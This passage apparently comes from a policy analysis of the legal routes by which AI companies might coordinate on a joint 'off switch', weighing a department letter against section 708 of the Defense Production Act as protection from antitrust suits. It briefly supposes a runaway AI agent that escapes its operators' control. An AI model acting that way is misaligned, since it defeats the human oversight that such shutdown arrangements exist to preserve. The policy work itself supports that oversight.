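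A favourable letter would state only what the department intends at present, and it would not stop a state attorney general or a subscriber from suing. Felstead mentions a stronger option, section 708 of the Defense Production Act. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies for national defence and gives those who carry them out a defence against antitrust claims. An administration that wanted a joint off switch could try this without waiting for Congress, though it would have to argue that stopping a runaway agent is a matter of national defence.
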